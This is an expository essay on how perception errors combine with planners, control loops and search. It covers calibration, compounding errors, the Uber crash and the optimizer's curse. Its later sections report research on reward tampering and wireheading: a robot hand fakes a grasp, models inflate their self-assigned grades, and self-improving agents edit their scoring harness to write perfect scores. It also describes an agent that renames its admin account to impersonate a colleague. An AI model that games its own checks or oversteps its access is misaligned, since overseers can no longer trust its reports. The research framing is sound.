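Apperceptive argues that a perceptual label should be judged by whether it is useful for behaviour, and recalls that the company Perceptive Automata had to develop its own ways of measuring this. Published methods for doing so are called planner-centric metrics. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced one that runs a planner on the detected objects and again on the true ones, then scores the detector by how far the planner's outputs differ. When online workers in the paper's study compared the quality of different detections in the same scene, they agreed with this score significantly more often than with standard metrics.

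The drawback is that the score depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing scores only if they come from the same planner, and checking that planner thoroughly first. In closed-loop tests in *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), one planner succeeded in 89.7 per cent of driving events when given perfect information about objects, while another succeeded in only 56.8 per cent. Better detection can do little to prevent the weaker planner's remaining failures.

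In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) ran the same detectors at low and high resolution, passed both outputs to the same planner or braking controller, and measured how much the higher resolution improved the decision. With one braking controller, it changed the loss on only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across the datasets and planners they tried, 34 to 62 per cent of the changes that affected the loss made the decision worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at high resolution that it had missed at low resolution, but the system misjudged the bus's position, put it in the car's path and braked hard unnecessarily.

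On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, standard measures of perceptual improvement and the effect on the decision had opposite signs in 25 to 51 per cent of the frames where both were non-zero. Using high resolution on every frame did not reliably reduce the braking loss. An ideal selector with advance access to the results could remove 31 per cent of that loss while using high resolution on at most a fifth of the frames. Selectors without that access achieved only part of this reduction, and most lost their advantage once Pham Cong and Ho counted the computing the selectors themselves used.

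Better information can hurt these controllers. Blackwell's theorem assumes a decision maker who knows how reliable each source is and adjusts to it, but the controllers applied one fixed rule to both outputs, and the high-resolution output replaced the other instead of adding to it. Starship's robots have the same problem with new object detectors.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the planner to choose which parts of a frame to examine closely. The method scans the frame at low resolution, then inserts imaginary objects into the scene to find where one would change the planner's action. At high resolution, it examines only those places and any detections the current action depends on, and it repeats the process until the action is stable. On three driving datasets, its action matched the one from processing the whole frame at high resolution in 97.5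 to 98.7 per cent of frames, using 22 to 27 per cent of the pixels.

Pham Cong and colleagues prove that, for some simple planners, the two actions always match if the detector finds the same objects in a cropped region as in the whole frame and the regions cover every place that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. The method is also designed only to match the full-frame detector, so if that detector misses a child, a perfect match repeats the mistake.

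### Calibration for decisions

A planner that compares a probability with a threshold relies on the module's calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that if predictions are calibrated, anyone who uses them to maximise a payoff does best by acting as though they were correct. This holds for any payoff, so the module's designers don't have to know how bad each error would be.

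Real modules are never perfectly calibrated, and *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proposes measuring miscalibration by its effect on decisions. Its Calibration Decision Loss is the most any user could gain from having the predictions corrected to the observed rates, across all decision tasks with payoffs on a fixed scale. Suppose a module reports a 0.05 per cent chance of an obstacle when the true rate is 0.5 per cent. The robot goes, with an expected loss of 5, when waiting would have an expected loss of about 1. If a miss were only as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 50 per cent, and the same miscalibration would cause no loss because going would be the right choice at either rate.

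This suggests requiring calibration only where it affects decisions. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines decision calibration relative to a stated set of loss functions. If a user's loss function is in the set, the user can't do better by switching to a decision rule designed for another loss function in the set. The supplier of a vision module would publish the set, and a robot maker would check whether it included the robot maker's losses for misses and false alarms. A module calibrated for sorting photographs might not provide this guarantee at a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

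Calibration does not make a module informative. In the 10,000-frame example, a module that reported a 1 per cent chance of an obstacle on every frame would be perfectly calibrated, and the robot would never move. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) raises the question of whether a calibrated predictor is always the better one to deploy, and the answer is no. Suppose detector B reported 90 per cent with every alarm and 0.05 per cent otherwise, although only 24 per cent of its alarms are real. It would be badly calibrated, but at the robot's threshold it would lead to the same actions as a corrected version. Its total cost would be 5,295, compared with 9,900 for the module that always reports 1 per cent.

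## How errors behave in a feedback loop

The calculations so far treated each decision on its own. But a moving agent decides many times a second, and each action changes what its perception module receives next. In this feedback loop, some errors disappear within a step or two, while others, even ones that start smaller, grow until the agent fails. Control theorists, who study the mathematics of steering a system by measuring it, worked out much of this decades before modern neural networks. Their "estimator" corresponds to the perception module and their "controller" to the planner.

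### Designing perception and control separately

According to the separation principle, engineers can design the estimator and the controller separately under three assumptions. The dynamics must be linear, so that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise. The noise, both in the world and in the sensors, must be Gaussian, which means it follows a bell curve. The penalty for deviations must be quadratic, so that doubling a deviation quadruples the penalty. One engineer can then build the most accurate possible estimator (a Kalman filter) without knowing how its estimates will be used, and another can design the best controller as if the exact state were available. Connecting the two gives the lowest expected penalty that any design can achieve.

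A single state variable $x$ is enough to show why it works. Let $u$ be the action, $w$ the noise in the world and $v$ the noise in the sensor reading $y$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + v_t$$

The estimator applies the same equation to its own estimate, then corrects the result by some multiple $L$ of the difference between the reading and the estimate:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = a \hat{x}_t + b u_t + L\,(y_t - \hat{x}_t)$$

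Subtracting one equation from the other gives the estimation error $e = x - \hat{x}$:

$$e_{t+1} = (a - L)\,e_t + w_t - L v_t$$

The action $u$ has cancelled out, so the controller's actions do not affect the accuracy of the estimate. The controller therefore does not need to account for perception when choosing an action.

A street robot doesn't meet these conditions. If a parked van blocks its view, it can see more by edging forward, so its actions affect its estimation error, and a good planner should sometimes move the robot to get a better view. The principle does not hold in general for nonlinear systems. A neural network's errors are also rarely Gaussian noise of a known size, and the harm from hitting a bus is not a quadratic function.

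### Doyle's counterexample

Even when the three assumptions hold, the design is optimal only if the engineers' model of the system is right. A controller that receives the exact state tolerates large modelling errors. For example, it keeps the system stable even if the actuators have little more than half the strength that the model assumes. It was an open question in the 1970s whether any such guarantee remained once the controller had to rely on a Kalman filter. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered it with a three-word abstract: "There are none." (LQG stands for linear, quadratic and Gaussian.)

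His counterexample has two state variables, one sensor and one actuator. Suppose the actuator is really $m$ times as strong as the model assumes. The loop can be stable only if

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}$$

where $d$ and $f$ depend on two settings, one for the assumed noise and one for how heavily the design penalises deviations. With both settings at 1, $d$ and $f$ are about 4.24, and $m$ has to lie between roughly 0.88 and 1.06. With both at 10,000, an actuator that is just 0.01 per cent too strong makes the system unstable. Doyle remarks that engineers had often adjusted designs in this direction in the hope of making them less sensitive.

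If the actuator's strength is wrong, the action no longer cancels in the error equation, and a term $(m-1)\,b\,u_t$ remains. The controller's actions then affect the estimation error, which affects the next action.

Doyle's example concerns a wrong model of the actuator, but it also applies to perception. In a loop with one sensor and one actuator, stability depends on the total amplification around the loop, so a sensor that over-reads by more than 6 per cent would also destabilise the first design. Not every such design is fragile, but optimality doesn't guarantee any stability margin, so engineers have to test the margins of each one.

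### A one-variable example

Suppose $x$ is how far a system has drifted from where it should be, and $x'$ is its value one step later:

$$x' = 3x + u, \qquad u = -3\hat{x}$$

The deviation triples at every step if the controller does not correct it. With a perfect estimate, the controller eliminates it in one step. The table shows the results of four kinds of perceptual error.

| Error in the estimate | Next state | Long-run result |
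|---|---|---|
| Independent random error, standard deviation 0.1 | $-3$ times the error | Standard deviation of about 0.3 |
| Constant over-reading by 0.1 | $-0.3$ | Stays at $-0.3$ |
| Under-reading by 40% | $3x - 1.8x = 1.2x$ | Grows by 20% per step |
| Exact, but one step late | $3x - 3x_{\text{previous}}$ | Swings that grow by about 73% per step |

When $x$ is 0.01, the under-reading module's error is only 0.004, far smaller than the typical random error in the first row. But the deviation grows to about 1 after 25 steps and about 91 after 50, while the system with the noisy module still fluctuates around zero.

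An ordinary accuracy test could easily rank these two modules in the wrong order, because it measures the size of errors when their form can matter more. In recordings of a well-controlled system, where $x$ always stays within 0.1 of zero, the under-reading module is never wrong by more than 0.04, so it gets the better score.

This loop is stable as long as the module under-reads by less than a third. The danger also depends on the controller and the world. If the engineers knew about the 40 per cent error, they could set $u = -5\hat{x}$ and compensate for it exactly. If deviations halved on their own instead of tripling, the same module with $u = -0.5\hat{x}$ would give $x' = 0.2x$, and nobody would notice the fault.

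Timing also matters for missed detections, where the module reports zero although $x$ is not zero. One isolated miss triples the deviation, and the next correct reading removes it. Ten misses in a row multiply it by 59,049. A detector that misses one frame in a hundred at random is therefore much safer here than one with the same miss rate whose misses come in a few long stretches. When engineers can prove that a loop stays within limits, the proof also requires a suitable form of error bound. In this example, it would be enough for the error to stay within 0.1, but not for it to stay within 40 per cent.

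### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

In the one-variable example, the module's error follows the same rule however large $x$ becomes. A learned module will probably get worse as the agent drifts, because the agent's own actions cause a distribution shift, moving the module's inputs away from its training data. If a network is trained on recordings of careful drivers, for example, its training data contain almost no views of the road from a car halfway onto the verge.

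Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, bound this effect for agents that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations the expert visits, and the task has $T$ steps. If errors did not affect later steps, the learner would make about $T\epsilon$ of them. But a first error may take the learner somewhere the expert never went, and it may then get every remaining step wrong. The first error can happen at any of $T$ steps and can lead to up to $T$ mistakes, so the expected number of mistakes can reach the order of $T^2\epsilon$. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, this compounding raises the limit from 0.1 mistakes to 10.

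The standard remedy is DAgger. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner plays, the expert gives the correct action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. The extra loss then grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ (unrelated to the action above) is the most loss a single mistake can add if the expert takes over right afterwards. This is small when the expert can recover within a few steps, but if a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

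Errors can compound exponentially in robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as forces and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some seemingly benign settings, an imitator's error while performing a task can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding is milder when actions are discrete, but in continuous control no change to the learning procedure alone can rule out the exponential case. Its two remedies are collecting more varied data and having the robot carry out several actions before it uses a new observation.

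A robot can do better by looking less often. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether compounding errors explain this, using a simulated robot arm that attaches a leg to a table. With only 100 demonstrations, compounding mattered a lot, and the best policy carried out four actions per look even when it could see everything the demonstrator's choices depended on. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, extra data changed the best number of actions per look only slightly.

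A lack of memory had a bigger effect. The policies received only the last two frames, whereas human demonstrators act partly on what happened earlier. Robots that looked often would hover over the table leg and repeat the alignment without ever grasping it. Once Zeng and colleagues gave the policies a longer history, frequent looking was best or nearly best in every simulated task. With 1,000 scripted demonstrations and 12 to 20 frames of history, the best policies succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy. The exponential results describe the worst case, and these experiments suggest that ordinary manipulation with a reasonable amount of data is often far from it.

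### Compounding in long-running software agents

Agents that operate computers can take hundreds of steps on a task. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of completing $N$ steps without an error is $p^N$. When $p$ is 99 per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is about 37 per cent. If the agent repairs half of its errors, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired errors rises to about 61 per cent, the same as if it had made errors half as often.

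In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks and found that agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was about 55 per cent in desktop tasks and 33 per cent in web tasks. In one case, an agent clicked the address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's website and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the site three steps later. Recovering from one error could also help an agent recover from later errors of the same type and complete its task.

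*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from 2,518 runs. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 per cent in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4 and 58.1 per cent. Agents solved the task in only 30.5 per cent of the runs where they made a clear first mistake. Solving the task is a stricter standard than the one Duan and colleagues used, since an agent can fix one error and still fail the task.

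The error rate may jump after a wrong step partly because some tasks are hard, which makes every step in them more likely to go wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment that separates this effect from the effect of earlier errors. Researchers inserted errors into a language model's record of its own earlier answers. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, so past errors do cause new ones. Larger models were no less susceptible, at least among those that answer without reasoning first.

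Feedback from the environment made a large difference in the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. In their own reasoning, software-engineering agents overlooked 76 per cent of their mistakes, but they still solved the task 72 per cent of the time because failing tests exposed the errors. Agents in the terminal tasks usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that noticing an error is of limited use if the agent can't tell whether its repair has worked.

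An agent can also damage the evidence it would need to correct its errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The agent's state estimate was wrong about whom it had asked, and renaming its account had made the user directory less accurate.

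Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. The original fault typically entered less than a fifth of the way through. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents do use such evidence. About 69 per cent of the mistakes that Rahman and colleagues classified were faults of action or planning rather than perception, but later steps build on a misread screen as they do on those faults.

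### The Uber crash of March 2018

A lack of memory also contributed to the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash almost second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software's classifications and predictions changed as follows.

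| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
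| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The perception module detected the pedestrian in time. At 5.6 seconds before the crash, she was about 350 feet away, and the system tracked her until impact. But it repeatedly changed her category and never classified her as a pedestrian.

The design of the rest of the system turned these changes into a much more serious error. Whenever the classification changed, the prediction software discarded the object's tracking history and treated the object as new. Without a history, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It therefore never predicted that she would continue across the road, although a few seconds of recorded positions would have suggested this.

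A steady label of "pedestrian" might have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing from the movement of someone it had continuously classified that way. But its designers had not programmed it to assume that pedestrians may cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered people crossing that way.

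At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. This delay was meant to let the software check the hazard while the human operator took over, but the software did not alert the operator during that second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. In terms of the earlier calculation, Uber reduced false alarms by accepting worse outcomes in real emergencies.

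The software also limited braking to 7 m/s², although the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and it limited how quickly the braking could build up. If it couldn't avoid a collision within those limits, it would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the crash, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because the software needed to recognise the danger earlier to avoid the collision safely. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would still have left an impact speed of 30 to 35 mph within the limits then in force, or 20 to 25 mph with the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash.

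Two other safeguards were missing. Uber disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The operator, who was streaming a video on her phone, looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one a few months earlier. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

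After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, allow for people crossing anywhere, and stop suppressing emergency braking. In the company's simulation of the same events, the new version classified the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because Uber had changed both the perception and the design around it, the simulation can't show which change would have been enough. Volvo's simulation comes closer to isolating the effect of the design. With the factory emergency braking switched on, and assuming ideal sensors, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

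## When the planner's search favours the module's errors

A planner can make perceptual errors more harmful before the agent moves. Suppose the delivery robot could cross a road at any of 100 places, and its perception module estimates how safe each one is. The planner picks the place with the best estimate. That place may be safer than the others, but the module is also more likely to have overrated it. This happens even if the module's errors are random and are too low as often as too high.

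The planner's search favours the module's errors only if they differ between options. A fault that makes every place look safer by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. Suppose option $i$ is really worth $\mu_i$ and its estimate is $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate, $i^*$. Then

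$$E[V_{i^*}] = E\big[\max_i V_i\big] \;\ge\; \max_i E[V_i] = \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}]$$

The first inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, which *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies to the same problem. The average of the maximum is at least as high as the maximum of the averages, because an upward error can lift a different option to the top each time. The second inequality holds because the planner can't pick anything better than the best option. So on average, the chosen option is worth no more than its estimate, and it is worth less whenever noise can change which option ranks first.

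*Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero. If the noise in the estimates is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three averages 0.85, all of it error. The overestimate grows with more options.

| Options compared | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
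| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of options. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper limit of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations for $n$ options, and a value of about 6.4 for ten billion options.

If the options are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking an overrated one. The harm comes when it compares the overrated option with one whose value is known. Suppose waiting is worth 0 and all 100 crossing places are really worth −1. If the noise in the module's estimates has a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking place will seem worth about +1.5, so the robot will cross when it should have waited.

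Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) give corrected figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing equals the standard deviation of the noise, the planner finds the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the original paper's 0.22. The disappointment almost disappears only when the spacing is about three times that standard deviation.

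### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner knew about such options before it looked at this one. If true values are normally distributed around a mean $m$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$E[\mu_i \mid V_i] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(V_i - m)$$

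This correction pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates further. When all the options are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and the correction removes all the apparent differences between them.

The corrected figure is the average true value of all the options that would produce that estimate. The planner chooses using only the estimates, so its choice adds no further information about the errors, and on average the chosen option's true value equals its corrected figure.

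If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers the value the planner expects but doesn't change the ranking. If some estimates are noisier than others, it can change which option ranks first. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau = 1$. A crossing place in plain view has an estimate of 1.0 with noise of 0.5, and a place half hidden by a van has an estimate of 1.8 with noise of 1.5. The corrected values are 0.8 and about 0.55, so the robot should cross at the place in plain view.

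All this depends on the planner having the right prior and noise model. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the correction, asked where the prior should come from. A company with years of recorded crossings can estimate a prior from them, but those records may be a poor guide to a new city.

Underestimating the noise is enough to bring the curse back. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the planner believes the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is really 2. The planner then multiplies estimates by 0.8 when it should multiply them by 0.2. The best of 1,000 estimates will be about 7.2, so the planner expects a true value of about 5.8 but gets about 1.4 on average.

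The shape of the distributions matters as well. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports simulations in which the correction assumed a normal prior but the true values had heavy tails, meaning that extreme values, though rare, were much more common than a bell curve would suggest. In the extreme case, the corrected estimates were worse than the raw ones. This kind of correction treats the high estimate of a rare, truly excellent option as if it were due to chance.

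Heavy-tailed errors are more dangerous. As a crude example, suppose that true values and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, except that one estimate in 1,000 comes from a glitch with noise of 100. Among 10,000 options, about ten estimates will be glitches, and the highest will be around 150. A planner that assumes normal noise halves this and expects about 75, but the option it chooses is worth about 0 on average. A planner that accounted for the glitches would heavily discount any estimate that high and choose the best of the ordinary-looking options, worth about 2.7.

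Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They consider an agent that accepts only options whose estimates exceed a threshold $t$, and ask what happens to the true value of those options as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[\mu \mid \mu + \varepsilon \ge t] = E[\mu]$$

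In the limit, the agent does no better than picking at random. But if the errors have very light tails, such as those of a bell curve, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, the average true value rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues study the reward models that companies use to train language models. The two they examined most closely looked mostly light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring. But they also say that the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and a perception module's errors certainly depend on what is in front of the camera.

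### Searches that exploit a learned model

A learned model usually has systematic errors as well as random ones, and a search can find them. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. A standard method that used predictive models both to choose the assignment and to evaluate it estimated gains of around 60 per cent.

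The usual defences do not rule this out. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the analysts use separate data for choosing and judging, yet the false gain can be arbitrarily large. A bias can be small across past decisions and much larger across the new decisions that the optimisation favours. Calibration on ordinary street scenes therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on the options that a planner picks. (The real refugee programmes may still work. After seeing the criticism, one research team produced estimates that do not rely on a model and did establish gains.)

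The best-known systematic errors of neural networks are adversarial examples, inputs optimised to produce a wrong answer. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) show a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels as a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. They argue that a planner can produce something similar without an attacker, because it searches for actions that a learned model predicts will succeed and can find ones for which that prediction is wrong.

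Tian and colleagues tested this on three published world models, networks that predict what a simulated agent's cameras will see after a series of actions. In one task, the agent must get through a door in a wall. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples again around those, and repeats this 30 times. After each round, the researchers carried out the plan the search had reached. The success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the model predicted throughout that the plans were getting better.

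Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems that the search had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8 per cent, so exploitation is common but far from universal.

For the wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the cause to the training data. The recorded positions moved only half as far as the agent did in the images, so the model underestimated how far an action would move it. The model's score on held-out data was normal, but the search favoured plans with oversized actions because the model's error made them look good. After the model was retrained on corrected positions, the success rate was 82 per cent.

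The model's predicted cost separated failing plans from working ones about as well as chance, and no other score based on its predictions did much better. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the wall task, but not on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. On the cube task, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

A consistency check worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted images, and penalised any plan whose actions differed from the inferred ones. Success on the wall task rose from 39 to 76 per cent, with almost no extra computation. But the check did not significantly help planners that had not been exploiting the model, and in one case success fell from 67 to 52 per cent.

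Frequent replanning also hides much of the problem. When the agent could stop each search after 10 rounds and make a second plan, it solved 88 per cent of the wall problems without the check and 89 per cent with it. On the cube task, the check raised success from 70 to 81 per cent even with replanning. Replanning helps only if the agent survives its first plan, so it may not help a robot whose first plan takes it in front of a bus.

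### Tampering with the sensors

The world models in those experiments were wrong about what the cameras would show. An agent that can affect its own sensors creates a different problem, because it can predict their readings correctly and still be wrong about the world. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that learned to position itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object.

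Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the extreme case in 2011 with the delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change its observations in any way. An idealised agent that maximises a reward signal would program the box to show the maximum reward. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain event would make itself observe it, and one that tries to predict its observations correctly would make them trivial to predict. Of the four types that Ring and Orseau compared, only an agent that seeks knowledge has no use for the box, since replacing its observations teaches it nothing about the world. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) calls this kind of short circuit an extreme instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

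In the expected utility formula, $U$ applies to states of the world, not to observations. A planner using this formula would have no reason to use the box, as long as it correctly predicted that the box changes only the sensor readings. But in practice, designers train agents with signals that come from sensors or from people looking at sensor data, and it is hard to ensure that the agent learns to value the state itself.

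*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published in 2021, turns this into a concrete problem. An AI operates a vault that protects a diamond. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and the planner searches for actions whose forecast video people like. One series of actions lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast is accurate, because the camera will show a diamond, so a better predictor would not help. A stronger search makes the planner more likely to find such actions.

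The predictor may well contain the information that the diamond is gone, but it is difficult to train the system to report it. If people reward answers that seem right to them, and they judge the training cases correctly, they will reward an honest report just as much as a report of what they would believe after watching the video.

Recent experiments have produced simple forms of tampering. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on several tasks and, in one condition, used each model's grade of its own work as the reward. On a summarising task, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A version with an external reward reached about 0.20 accuracy. When the grade no longer determined the reward, the models inflated it less but still overrated their summaries considerably. This set-up makes tampering very easy, because the model only has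 to write down a high number.

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a simple grid world extra reward for satisfying internal needs, then added an action that reset the needs directly. With this action available, agents learned to find a key, open a door and reach the goal in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. The extra reward was capped, and Metoyer's calculations show that on every layout examined an agent could earn more by solving the task, perhaps resetting its needs once or twice on the way, than by resetting them constantly. The agents failed to learn this, but a small penalty for each reset fixed the problem in every run of one configuration. A corruptible signal can therefore prevent an agent from learning a task even when a perfect planner would rarely tamper with it.

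Agents that rewrite their own software have more to tamper with. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined published records from five systems that repeatedly edit the code that runs and scores them. A language model acting as auditor found at least one edit that compromised this process in 18 to 85 per cent of the iterations, depending on the system. An edit might, for example, replace a recorded score with a perfect one. These figures depend on the auditor's judgement, and in tests with planted edits it missed a quarter of the bad ones and flagged about 6 per cent of the harmless ones. They also don't distinguish careless edits from deliberate ones. Even so, an agent that uses such scores to select its next version is relying on a measurement its own edits can corrupt.

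### Rewriting the part that predicts

In a 2012 online discussion, Yudkowsky said that locking an agent's utility function achieves nothing if something can still rewrite the code that predicts consequences. He was replying to a suggestion to protect the most important code the way an operating system protects its kernel.

Suppose $U$ is locked and an intruder who wants to maximise a different function, $Q$, can change only the predictor. The intruder's predictor computes the real consequences of every action and finds the action that is best for $Q$. It then reports that this action leads to an outcome with a high $U$ score and that every other action leads to a lower one. The planner compares the reported outcomes using $U$ exactly as its designers wrote it, and picks the intruder's action.

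Anyone who controls the predictions of a planner that maximises expected utility can make it choose any action $a^*$, unless $U$ rates all states equally. They can replace $P(s' \mid \hat{s}, a)$ with a false version in which $a^*$ certainly leads to the state with the highest utility and every other action leads to the state with the lowest.

Control over the perception module gives slightly less power. A false $\hat{s}$ can make the planner choose an action only if that action would be best in some state that the module can report. This does little to protect the robot at the kerb, because crossing and waiting are each best in some such state.

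A participant in the same discussion suggested testing the predictor on cases with known answers and drastically lowering the utility if it failed. The participant also recognised that a malicious predictor could answer the test cases correctly and give false answers in all other cases. Locking the predictor as well is largely impractical for an agent that has to learn, because learning changes its predictions.

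The argument is sound, but it is about a predictor that something has rewritten for a purpose. Ordinary errors do not all favour a rival goal, so the argument applies only if something supplies $Q$, such as an attacker, a bad self-modification or a module with its own objective. A planner's search produces a weaker version of this effect by selecting whichever errors make an action look good according to $U$. In Tian and colleagues' wall task, the planner followed false predictions of success that nobody had planted.

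### An agent in two parts

In the part of *Embedded Agency* about subsystems, on MIRI's website, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with an epistemic subsystem, which aims for accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. An instrumental subsystem that becomes much more capable than the epistemic one may try to fool it, because false good news counts as success. An epistemic subsystem that becomes too strong could also cause bad outcomes. A reader suggested that if its only aim is accurate beliefs, it might try to make the world more predictable by getting rid of anything surprising.

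Demski and Garrabrant call this a "straw agent design" and say it is not very realistic to treat the subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. They use it to argue for what they call robustness to relative scale, which means that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful. For example, if a company upgrades its robot's planner but keeps the old perception module, the new planner may search hard enough to find perception errors that the previous planner never reached.

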